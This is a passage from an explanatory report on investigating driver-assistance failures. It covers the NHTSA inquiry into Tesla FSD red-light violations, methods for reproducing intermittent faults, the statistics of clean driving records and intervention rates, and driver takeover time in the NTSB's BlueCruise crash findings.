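An anonymous owner's post on the Not a Tesla App forum, *North Phoenix-area FSD testers, try this?*, includes several of the necessary details. The owner wrote that FSD version 12.5.4.1 had twice failed to slow for the same light in Phoenix as it turned yellow and then red, so the driver had to brake hard. The owner named the road and direction and asked whether others could confirm the problem. The owner also wrote that the display showed all three lights as red once the car had stopped, but this doesn't establish whether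 the software had detected the red lights a few seconds earlier, when it should have been braking.

Two events described by one owner are only a lead. Asking other owners to reproduce them on public roads is dangerous, because a successful test means the car is about to run a red light. It is much safer to have a trained driver do this on a closed road, with a clear rule for when to brake.

A return visit can mislead if conditions have changed since the failure. The car may have received new software or map data, so clean passes may reflect an unannounced update. A nervous driver may also approach more slowly than on the original trip, which matters if the failure depends on speed. If the failure does recur, its cause is still unknown, but the investigator can now vary one condition at a time.

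### The red lights in Joppa

NHTSA's investigation PE25012 includes a set of red-light failures whose diagnosis changed because they happened repeatedly at the same place. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the case on 7 October 2025. The investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and looks at traffic violations with FSD engaged, mainly running red lights and entering opposing lanes. By then, NHTSA had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

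The red-light reports consisted of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports, and four of the crashes caused injuries. Before opening the case, NHTSA worked with Maryland's state police and transportation authority and learned that several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa. It took this as a sign that the problem "may be repeatable", although each report alone could look like a random lapse by a system that normally stops.

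The United States has about 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. If 25 reports were scattered among them at random, the chance that any two would share an intersection would be about one in 1,000. The true chance is higher, because traffic is concentrated at busy intersections and one owner may report the same place twice. Even so, several incidents at one intersection suggest that something about the place is part of the triggering condition.

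The cause could be the angle of the signals, a green light meant for another lane, or an error in the map. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, in Tesla's owner's manual, explains that the feature uses GPS data as well as the forward cameras, so incorrect location data is a plausible cause. In at least some of the six crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was red. That makes it less likely that the software had overlooked the intersection, though NHTSA did not specify whether these crashes happened in Joppa.

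Local authorities can help with this kind of diagnosis because they have records covering many cars at one place. Police reports can connect crashes involving different owners, and a transport authority may know the signal timing or have a record of roadworks. NHTSA did not list which records the Maryland agencies provided, but the agencies helped show that the incidents formed a pattern, which no single driver could have recognised.

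NHTSA understood that Tesla had since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but did not describe the action. Correcting a map entry may have solved the problem in Joppa without helping at other intersections with the same error, while a change to the perception or planning software could have a wider benefit. Driving through the Joppa intersection without a failure would not distinguish between these possibilities. Tesla's engineers could do so by replaying an old recording with every combination of the old and new software and maps. Tests at other intersections with a similar layout would show how far the repair extends.

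By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the map version at each location and for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the software classified the signals and whether that classification was accurate or conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked how consistently FSD obeys each type of traffic law, which is the central question for an intermittent failure.

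Tesla needed more time to respond to NHTSA's information request. Its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records, and 8,313 records still needed manual review in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla could review about 300 a day, but expected to analyse only ten incidents a week in detail. At that rate, the 80 reports cited in NHTSA's letter would take eight weeks if each describes a different incident. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February, and Tesla expected to ask for a second extension.

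Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still open. It appears to have remained open on 5 December 2026, with no public sign that it had been upgraded to an engineering analysis, been closed or led to a recall. Tesla's explanation of the Joppa failures is not public either.

### Isolating the cause

Once a failure recurs even occasionally, the investigator can look for its cause by removing parts of the situation. Delta debugging does this systematically. As Valle and colleagues explain, the method divides the input into parts and tests both each part alone and the input without that part. Any smaller version that still fails becomes the new starting point. If none fails, it divides the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. In a recorded drive, the elements might be a stretch of road, a cyclist, a shadow or a delayed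 message.

The classic method assumes that one test gives a definite answer, which is wrong for an intermittent failure. Suppose a simulated drive fails in 30% of runs, and an engineer removes the shadow and gets a clean run. That would happen 70% of the time even if the shadow were irrelevant. The engineer needs nine clean runs in a row to bring this chance below 5%. Testing eight suspected factors this way takes up to 72 runs, and if none of the factors matters, there is still a 28% chance that at least one will wrongly appear necessary for the failure. Using sixteen runs for each factor reduces that chance to about 3%.

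Valle and colleagues developed versions of delta debugging for systems whose results vary between runs. These versions run a reduced test repeatedly to check whether it produces the same kind of failure with similar statistical characteristics, because a shortened drive that ends in a different crash no longer tests the original problem. The faster versions try several removals before validating them, and go back if one turns out to be wrong. One version also looks for stable moments in the scene where a shorter test could start.

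The test-reduction methods were tried on an elevator system, a small mobile robot and a robotic arm. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added irrelevant variation. The same should apply to a car. If a 20-minute drive ends with a missed stop, a test that starts 15 seconds before the stop gives small differences less time to accumulate. But none of the three systems was a car, and shortening the drive would hide an error that grows with running time, as in the Patriot missile system.

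Removing factors one at a time can also miss a combination. Suppose a car fails in 30% of runs with both low sun and a wet road, but in only 1% with either alone. Removing either factor almost eliminates the failure, so two engineers who each tested one could both believe they had found the whole cause. They would need to test all four combinations to discover that the factors work together. If either factor alone is enough to cause the failure, removing just one changes little, and an engineer could wrongly rule out both.

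In a modular system, engineers can also replace the data passed between modules. If they give the planner a corrected object list and the car stops for the van, the original list caused the failure. They can then delete the van from the list in a normal drive. If the car makes the same error, the missing van is enough to cause it. Shaw and colleagues note that many debugging methods assume such access to internal modules. With an end-to-end network, engineers mostly have to vary the inputs and observe the steering and speed.

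Professional testers use most of these methods, but the nine whom Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no effective general solution for failures they could not reproduce. One system tester at a Chinese carmaker said such failures often require coordination between test teams, the engineers responsible for the system and outside suppliers. A product engineer at another company said it was difficult to get complete logs from cars in other regions, where data may have to stay within national borders.

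The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts and relied on their accounts without inspecting their companies' test records. A company with a better method might also prefer to keep it private. But the finding is plausible, since reproducing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 passes can easily exceed a test budget. Two interviewees said that constraints on time and equipment can force teams to accept known limitations. A team that has to stop before reproducing a failure can still change what the cars record, for example by saving the processor load and raw images whenever similar conditions occur, so that it has better evidence if the failure happens again.

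## Estimating how often the system fails

An investigator who cannot reproduce a failure still needs to know how often it happens. A record of 10,000 miles without a serious error limits how high the failure rate can be, but the limit is much looser than most people would guess. Many owners with such a record conclude that serious errors must be extremely rare, which the record is too short to show.

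### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system has the same chance, p, of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

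For 10,000 miles without a failure, the limit is 3/10,000, or about one failure per 3,300 miles. At that rate, one driver in 20 would still complete 10,000 miles without a failure. At one failure per 50,000 miles, 82% of drivers would. If Krikorian drove 10,000 miles a year, his three years without a failure exclude only rates above one failure per 10,000 miles, assuming that updates during those years did not change the failure rate.

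The human crash rate is a much harder standard to test against. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that the United States had 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or about one per 533,000 miles. The comparison is rough, because a software failure is not a crash, many crashes involve two vehicles, and police never hear about some minor ones. To show from experience that the system fails less than once per 533,000 miles, a driver would need 1.6 million miles without a failure, or 160 years of driving at 10,000 miles a year.

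Some published records are longer. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes one owner's Model 3. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's statement in July 2026 that its robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles without a supervising driver and with no notable incidents. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports about 994,000 miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance, but elsewhere gives the distance as 793,000 miles.

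| Record | Miles | What did not happen | Rates the record excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Model 3 (Richman) | 20,000 | An intervention | Above one per 6,700 miles |
| Robotaxis (Compton) | 380,000 | A "notable" incident | Above one per 127,000 miles |
| European test cars (Tesla) | 994,000 | A collision due to FSD | Above one per 331,000 miles |

None of these records is long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one per 533,000 miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed at that rate would have about an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without a crash. The European total also combines different types of road, and only about 60,000 of its miles were on local streets, enough to rule out rates above one collision per 20,000 miles there. Trained drivers were supervising the system, so the record reflects their skill as well as the software.

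The 20,000-mile record is also weak evidence because it made the news for being exceptional. Suppose FSD needed an intervention once every 2,000 miles on average, and 500,000 owners each drove 20,000 miles. About 23 would finish without intervening, just by luck. The rule of three assumes the car was chosen before the drive, so it doesn't apply to a record picked out afterwards for being the best.

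### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a clean record must be far longer to be useful for estimating their rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US death rate on the roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

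A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²). At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

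The website Driverless Future objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, raising the figure from 275 million miles to 291 million. NHTSA counted 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, which gives a current figure of about 272 million miles.

Testing the rate of less serious events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, for which 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough. Their method also applies to supervised systems, but it then measures the software and driver together. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the crash record will show only the one they miss.

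### Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

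An alternative is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. The fitted curve predicted that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each successive bug causes failures less often than the one before.

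Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is relatively modest. He and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone with no strong prior belief about the failure rate, who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, can expect only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Confidence in a much longer failure-free run has to come from something other than the test.

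Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 3 million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Testing a car against that rate takes far fewer hours than testing an aircraft against its target, and a large enough fleet can collect them. It is harder to establish whether all those hours are evidence about the same failure rate.

### When miles are not equal

The rule of three assumes that miles are independent, but 10,000 miles on one commute are not, as the earlier example of low sun showed. An average also depends on the mix of roads. Suppose a system fails once per 10,000 miles on highways and once per 1,000 miles elsewhere. With 36% of the driving off the highway, it fails once per 2,360 miles overall. If that share rises to 42%, the figure drops to 2,090 miles, even though the software is no worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical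 commentary, finds a shift of this size in Tesla's own safety reports between November 2025 and October 2026.

Software updates are the most difficult problem in estimating how often a supervised system fails, because strictly, each new version starts with no miles. Ignoring earlier miles is too pessimistic when an update changes only a parking feature, but more reasonable when it retrains the driving network, which can introduce regressions. An owner's total mileage usually covers many versions, and few owners know how much of it applies to the current one.

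### Many causes that each occur once

Fixing failures as they appear works well if a few causes account for most of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may not be true of driving. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles and compares two possible explanations.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times. Engineers can then find and fix nearly all of them. But the same overall rate, one surprise per million miles, could come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles would again produce about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all would be different, covering only about 1% of the kinds that exist. Fixing them all would raise the average distance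 between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when rare events make up so much of its total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing the failures that occur. It proposes that a car should also be able to recognise when it has met something unfamiliar and stay safe while uncertain. FSD's degradation detection allegedly lacked this kind of ability in glare and fog.

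It is not known whether real driving is this heavy-tailed, and Koopman put a question mark after the term on his slide. Developers can check by calculating the share of recorded failures whose cause has appeared only once. By a standard statistical result, this share roughly equals the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. After a billion miles, it would be close to zero if there were 100 possible causes and about 99% if there were 100,000. No carmaker appears to have published this figure.

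The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. A network trained on one overturned truck may also get better at recognising overturned buses and trailers. If each of the roughly 1,000 repairs also fixed 20 related kinds, about a fifth of all surprises would disappear, and the distance between the remaining ones would rise to 1.25 million miles. This would be a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the first explanation would allow.

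### What billions of miles add

Large fleets have weakened part of the case against testing. Tesla reports that its customers have driven over 6.5 billion miles on FSD, nearly 2 billion of them in 2025. At the 2025 rate, they cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks. If there were 100,000 kinds of surprise, 6.5 billion miles of driving would still reveal only about 6% of them. But the fleet can measure the more common failures precisely, provided the cars record them.

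Fleet mileage can also help engineers judge whether an update has made a failure more common. Bayesian statistics combines what they believed beforehand with new results. Suppose the old version had a certain failure once per 5 million miles, and experience suggests that one update in 20 makes such a failure ten times as frequent. The new version then covers a million miles without the failure. A version as good as the old one would have an 82% chance of doing so, and a version ten times worse would have a 14% chance. Weighting each by its starting probability lowers the estimated chance that the update is bad from 5% to about 0.9%. Once every car has the update, the fleet covers a million miles in under five hours.

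Small changes take much longer to rule out. If engineers feared that an update had only doubled the failure rate, the same million miles without a failure would reduce the probability of that from 5% to 4.1%. The result also depends on the initial 5%, which engineers have to justify from previous updates. If an update introduces a kind of failure that they haven't seen before, previous updates offer little guidance.

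Testing can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose glare affects one in 1,000 approaches to a stopped vehicle, and the car fails to detect the vehicle in 5 of 100 simulated approaches with glare. Glare would then cause an estimated one failure in 20,000 approaches (5% of one in 1,000). Without adjusting for how rarely glare occurs, engineers would overstate the danger a thousandfold. DNV, a company that assesses industrial safety, recommends drawing some tests from normal driving, which limits the error in the estimate if engineers have misjudged where the risk lies.

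### Interventions, critical interventions and crashes

All these calculations require a definition of failure. Crashes are the most objective measure but the rarest, and the driver prevents many. Interventions are far more common, but they include cases where the driver was merely impatient. Critical interventions fall between the two. The FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives, calls an intervention critical if it was needed for safety, for example to avoid an accident or running a red light. Interventions for a wrong lane or a lack of courtesy are non-critical. The distinction is useful, but it depends on the driver's guess about what the car would have done next.

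Tesla's European tests show how much a system's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. From June to November 2025, trained drivers repeated fixed routes in six cities, and Tesla scored how FSD handled each junction, crossing and similar feature. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in about 233,000 tests, but it also reports 2,267 failed tests, in which the driver intervened to keep the car safe or legal. At traffic lights, FSD failed about one test in 40. Based on the route lengths and numbers of runs, the cars drove roughly 14,200 miles, or about six miles per failed test. This is not an estimate for ordinary driving, because Tesla chose difficult routes and one intervention may count as a failure at both an intersection and its traffic light.

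In 2024, AMCI tested a Model 3 with FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 over more than 1,000 miles of city streets, country roads, mountain roads and highways. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that the drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles, counting interventions of every kind. In one case the car ran a red light at night, and in another it crossed a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. Given chance variation, the true average on those roads could be anywhere from about 11 to 17 miles between interventions. The overall rate gives little information about the pattern that most concerned the testers, in which the car handled a place repeatedly and then failed there.

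That software is now two years old, and the best independent figures for later versions come from the tracker. According to Fortune (2025), its users reported a critical intervention every 40 miles in cities in January 2025, up from 21 previously, and about every 340 miles in cities and on highways combined in July. By June 2026, the combined figure had reached about 1,950 miles for version 14, according to *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis on a personal blog. That is about five times the figure for a late release of version 13. These figures cannot be compared directly with AMCI's 13 miles, which included non-critical interventions.

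The blog post's title refers to an apparent drop from version 14.1's initial figure of 9,300 city miles per critical intervention. The figure fell sharply when version 14.2 reached many more owners. The analysis attributes this mainly to the small number of early drives, and the arithmetic supports that. If the 9,300 miles contained a single critical intervention, the true average could plausibly have been as low as 1,700 miles. The analysis did find a real regression in version 14.3.2, which showed up in interventions of all kinds but not in critical ones, since a change can be detected sooner in common events, even if they matter less.

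The tracker's data come from volunteers, who tend to be experienced and enthusiastic. They may choose roads that suit the system, or take over before an error becomes critical. The site also recognises its top contributors each week, which rewards long distances. Since version 14.3.3, released in May 2026, FSD has shown drivers how far they have gone since their last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver who wants to keep the streak going may hesitate to take over, which would improve the statistics without improving the software. Other biases make FSD look worse. For example, a nervous driver may intervene when the car was about to brake anyway.

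The large rise between versions is probably real, because these biases would have had to change a lot to produce a fivefold difference. The figure of 1,950 miles is much less certain. An independent test on representative roads would need about 187,000 miles to measure it to within 20%. A 1,000-mile test like AMCI's would have a 60% chance of recording no critical interventions.

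## Whether the driver could have intervened in time

Intervention counts leave out the errors that drivers failed to catch. After a crash, an investigator has to work out whether the driver could have caught the error in time. If the obstacle was in view for five seconds, the driver had less than five seconds to intervene, because some of that time passed before anyone could tell that the car would not stop, and by the end it was too late to stop it. Investigators use a time budget to separate these periods from the time in which the driver could have intervened.

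### Building a time budget

The investigator needs to find four moments: when the error first became visible, when a watching driver could first tell it from normal behaviour, when action could last have prevented the crash, and when the driver acted.

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, towards a stopped car 145 metres ahead, which it will reach in five seconds. The driving system usually starts braking at about this distance, slowing the car at a comfortable 2.9 metres per second squared, but this time it does not. Nothing seems wrong to the driver at first, because the system sometimes brakes up to a second later than usual. The delay becomes longer than any the driver has seen before only when the car is four seconds from impact.

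Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 60 metres, so the driver must start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. That leaves 1.9 of the five seconds to realise that the car is not going to stop, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal.

| Moment | Time before impact | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The system would normally begin to brake | 5.0 s | 145 m |
| A watching driver could tell that something is wrong | 4.0 s | 116 m |
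| Last chance to stop by braking hard | 2.1 s | 60 m |
| The driver brakes | 1.5 s | 44 m |

This driver brakes 0.6 seconds too late and hits the stopped car at about 34 mph, but even late braking can make injuries less severe. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its final report on two BlueCruise crashes, includes a similar calculation for automatic braking. A car travelling at 74 mph that brakes as hard as it can from 146 feet away hits a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. In crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. An investigator should therefore estimate the impact speed as well as assess whether the driver could have avoided the crash.

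The result depends heavily on the assumptions. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, braking has to begin 3.6 seconds before impact, which leaves the driver less than half a second. Steering may still avoid the collision when it is too late to brake. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves two metres in one second, but this helps only if the next lane is clear and the driver keeps control.

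The hardest moment to establish is when a watching driver could have told that something was wrong, because it depends on what the system normally does. Fleet data can help. If the same software had begun to brake by 116 metres in 95 of 100 similar approaches, an investigator has good grounds for using that distance to mark the moment. Without such data, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure.

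### Takeover after a warning and after a silent failure

If a warning had sounded five seconds before impact in the example, the driver would have had 2.9 seconds to respond instead of 1.9. After a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem before responding.

Most research concerns drivers' responses to warnings. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the warning, or from the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds overall and 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems, but averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

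In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a warning, the warning shortened takeover time by an average of 0.58 seconds. Across all 520 averages, however, the mean was 2.75 seconds with a warning and 2.40 seconds without one, probably because experiments without warnings more often involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. Only 34 of the averages came from conditions without a warning.

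Ordinary drivers would probably be slower than these averages. Participants took control about a second sooner the second time than the first, and most of the studies tested each person in more than one condition. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 experiments used real cars. However, people take longer to respond when they have more time, so a slow response to a distant obstacle doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average.

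People often say that a driver needs five to eight seconds to take over. The origin of this figure is unclear, and it is well above the measured average. It is closer to the warning time that some researchers think a system should give. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than seven seconds too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. Such recommendations give a distracted driver time to look up and understand the scene after a warning. They do not include the time needed to notice a silent failure or measure how quickly an attentive driver can brake.

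A recommended warning time also has to be longer than the average response time, because many drivers are slower than average. Suppose takeover times in some situation average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow the skewed distribution typical of human response times. If drivers have exactly 2.7 seconds, about four in ten will be too late. About 5.2 seconds would be enough for 95% of them.

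Wang and colleagues studied silent failures directly by putting 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver encountered six failures on a city route, such as the system not reacting to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers took over in about 85% of the events, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have occurred. They acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about a second later when the hazard was hidden at first.

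The 85% probably overstates how many crashes the drivers would have avoided. The simulator counted a takeover as successful once the driver had turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event. At 30 mph, a driver who brakes hard has to start about one second before impact to stop in time. At 40 mph it is 1.3 seconds, so the average takeover would have been too late to stop. The drivers had also practised with one silent failure, and three-quarters of them had an experimental display showing what the system had detected or planned. Drivers who are not expecting a failure and have no such display would probably do worse.

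### Seeing the hazard without recognising the failure

When there is a stopped car ahead, a person driving manually has to see it and brake, but a person supervising the system also has to predict whether the system will brake. That prediction can be wrong even when they see the car clearly.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using cars whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to intervene to avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the instructions nor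 the reminders prevented these crashes. The researchers concluded that drivers must also understand that they need to act.

With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. The figure also combines collisions with the car and the bag, and some drivers may not have thought the bag worth avoiding. Drivers may also have felt safer on a test track than on a road. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against treating a driver's gaze as proof of readiness, because the drivers who hit the object were looking at it.

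*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, is consistent with this. Drivers reacted to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when a hands-off system was driving than when they drove themselves. An isolated difference in when they first looked at a pedestrian may have been due to chance, so much of the delay may have come after they saw the hazard. When driving manually, most acted early instead of waiting until they had to react.

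Expectations also affect how well people recognize hazards. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people briefly viewed road scenes. They could detect a hazard in less than half a second when half the scenes contained one, but they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred did. The percentage does not apply directly to drivers, who watch the road continuously, but the comparison suggests why a system that rarely fails can be hard to supervise.

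Looking away briefly also slows the driver's response after they look back. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, just as drivers returned their eyes to the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and did not crash. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 65 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in that extra half-second.

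### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's report of 31 March 2026 gives its final findings and probable causes for the two BlueCruise crashes in 2024. The collision-avoidance system gave no useful warning in either case, so both were silent failures in practice. In Philadelphia, it requested an alert only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

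The table combines the NTSB's estimates of how long the stationary vehicle could have been in view with a calculation that assumes hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Case | Longest clear view | Braking must begin | Time to recognise and react |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 75 mph | 12 s | 2.4 s before impact | 9.6 s |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 5 s | 2.3 s before impact | 2.7 s |
| Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit | 7.9 s | 1.4 s before impact | 6.5 s |

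In San Antonio, a Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at night. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. But the driver could not have used the whole 9.6 seconds, because a distant car that has stopped looks much like one that is moving. The main clue that it has stopped is how quickly it grows in the driver's view. At 12 seconds away, a car 1.7 metres wide takes up a quarter of a degree and grows by only 0.02 degrees in the next second. At four seconds away, it grows by 0.24 degrees in the next second, about 11 times as much.

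If the driver could not have recognised that the Honda was stationary until five seconds before impact, he would have had 2.6 seconds to start braking. That is much less time than the 12-second view suggests, but he did not brake or steer at all. A driver ahead of him had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. The NTSB concluded that the driver who hit the Honda had an adequate opportunity to respond but did not because the navigation display had distracted him and he relied too much on BlueCruise.

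The gaze data support this. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Neither alert warned him about the Honda, but after the second he still had 5.6 seconds in which to start braking. In the last five seconds, he looked mainly at the central screen. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise still classified him as attentive, because each short glance at the road restarted its five-second distraction timer.

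In the Philadelphia crash, by contrast, the monitoring system detected the driver looking ahead for the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what appears to be a phone between the wheel and her view of the road. She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, compared with Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08.

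The time she had to react is less certain, because a car ahead of her may have hidden the stationary vehicles until it swerved around them. The BlueCruise module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, so the NTSB could not determine when that car changed lanes. If the car blocked her view until three seconds before impact, she would have had to start braking within 0.7 seconds to stop in time, which hardly anyone could have done.

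Even with the full five-second view, she had 2.7 seconds, which is about the average takeover time, so many sober drivers would have been too late to stop at that speed. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive driver travelling at the posted limit would likely have had time to detect the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. Speed was therefore a large part of the problem, and the NTSB listed the driver's speeding as a contributing factor, along with Ford's design, which allowed the car to travel that fast in a work zone.

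These findings do not determine criminal guilt. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

### When the car steers towards the danger

The time available to the driver has to be assessed differently for the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. Walter Huang died after his Tesla Model X drifted into a damaged highway barrier with driver assistance engaged. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), investigators attributed the crash to a combination of gaps in the system's design and Huang's overreliance on it. The NTSB published its final report in 2020.

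A driver may see a barrier beside the lane for many seconds without having any reason to act. Investigators should therefore count the driver's available time from when the car begins to leave its proper path. If a car at 65 mph leaves its path 100 metres before a barrier, the driver has 3.4 seconds to notice and steer back, or 6.9 seconds if it leaves at 200 metres. An investigator would take the actual distance from the steering and position logs. Even if overreliance explains why the driver didn't respond, the investigator still has to work out how much time he had.

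Whether a driver can correct a steering error in time depends heavily on how fast the error develops. A car two metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 80 centimetres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 20 centimetres a second, it takes four seconds to reach the line, and a driver can correct it with a small movement of the wheel. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the line in 0.9 seconds, less than half the average Level 2 takeover time.

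Keeping hands on the wheel can help most when the system turns suddenly, because they may resist the turn before the driver has understood it. An FSD Beta user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said that taking over was easy because the system disengaged automatically if the wheel jerked while they were holding it. Holding the wheel helps much less when the system fails to brake, since the wheel may not move at all.

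### Errors that drivers catch routinely

Crash investigations give a one-sided picture of supervision because they leave out the errors that drivers correct without harm. AMCI's testers corrected many such errors, as did the Tesla owners who overrode phantom braking with the accelerator.

Many errors are easy to catch because they are slow or obvious. If the car signals for the wrong exit or hesitates at an empty junction, the driver has several seconds to react, and waiting too long usually causes only a detour or annoys the driver behind. A driver approaching a red light at 30 mph can stop within about 13 metres by braking hard. If the car has not begun to slow 40 metres from the line, the driver still has two seconds in which to start braking. This assumes the driver knows the light is red and does not expect the car to brake at the last moment.

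Drivers can also give themselves more time by intervening before they are sure they need to. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated test vehicles for a living and had learned to brake, steer or take over early in situations that the software handled badly. In the 65 mph example, a driver who brakes as soon as the system is later than usual, without waiting to see whether it will brake, gains up to one second. However, intervening early leads to more unnecessary interventions, and an ordinary owner may not know which situations call for it.

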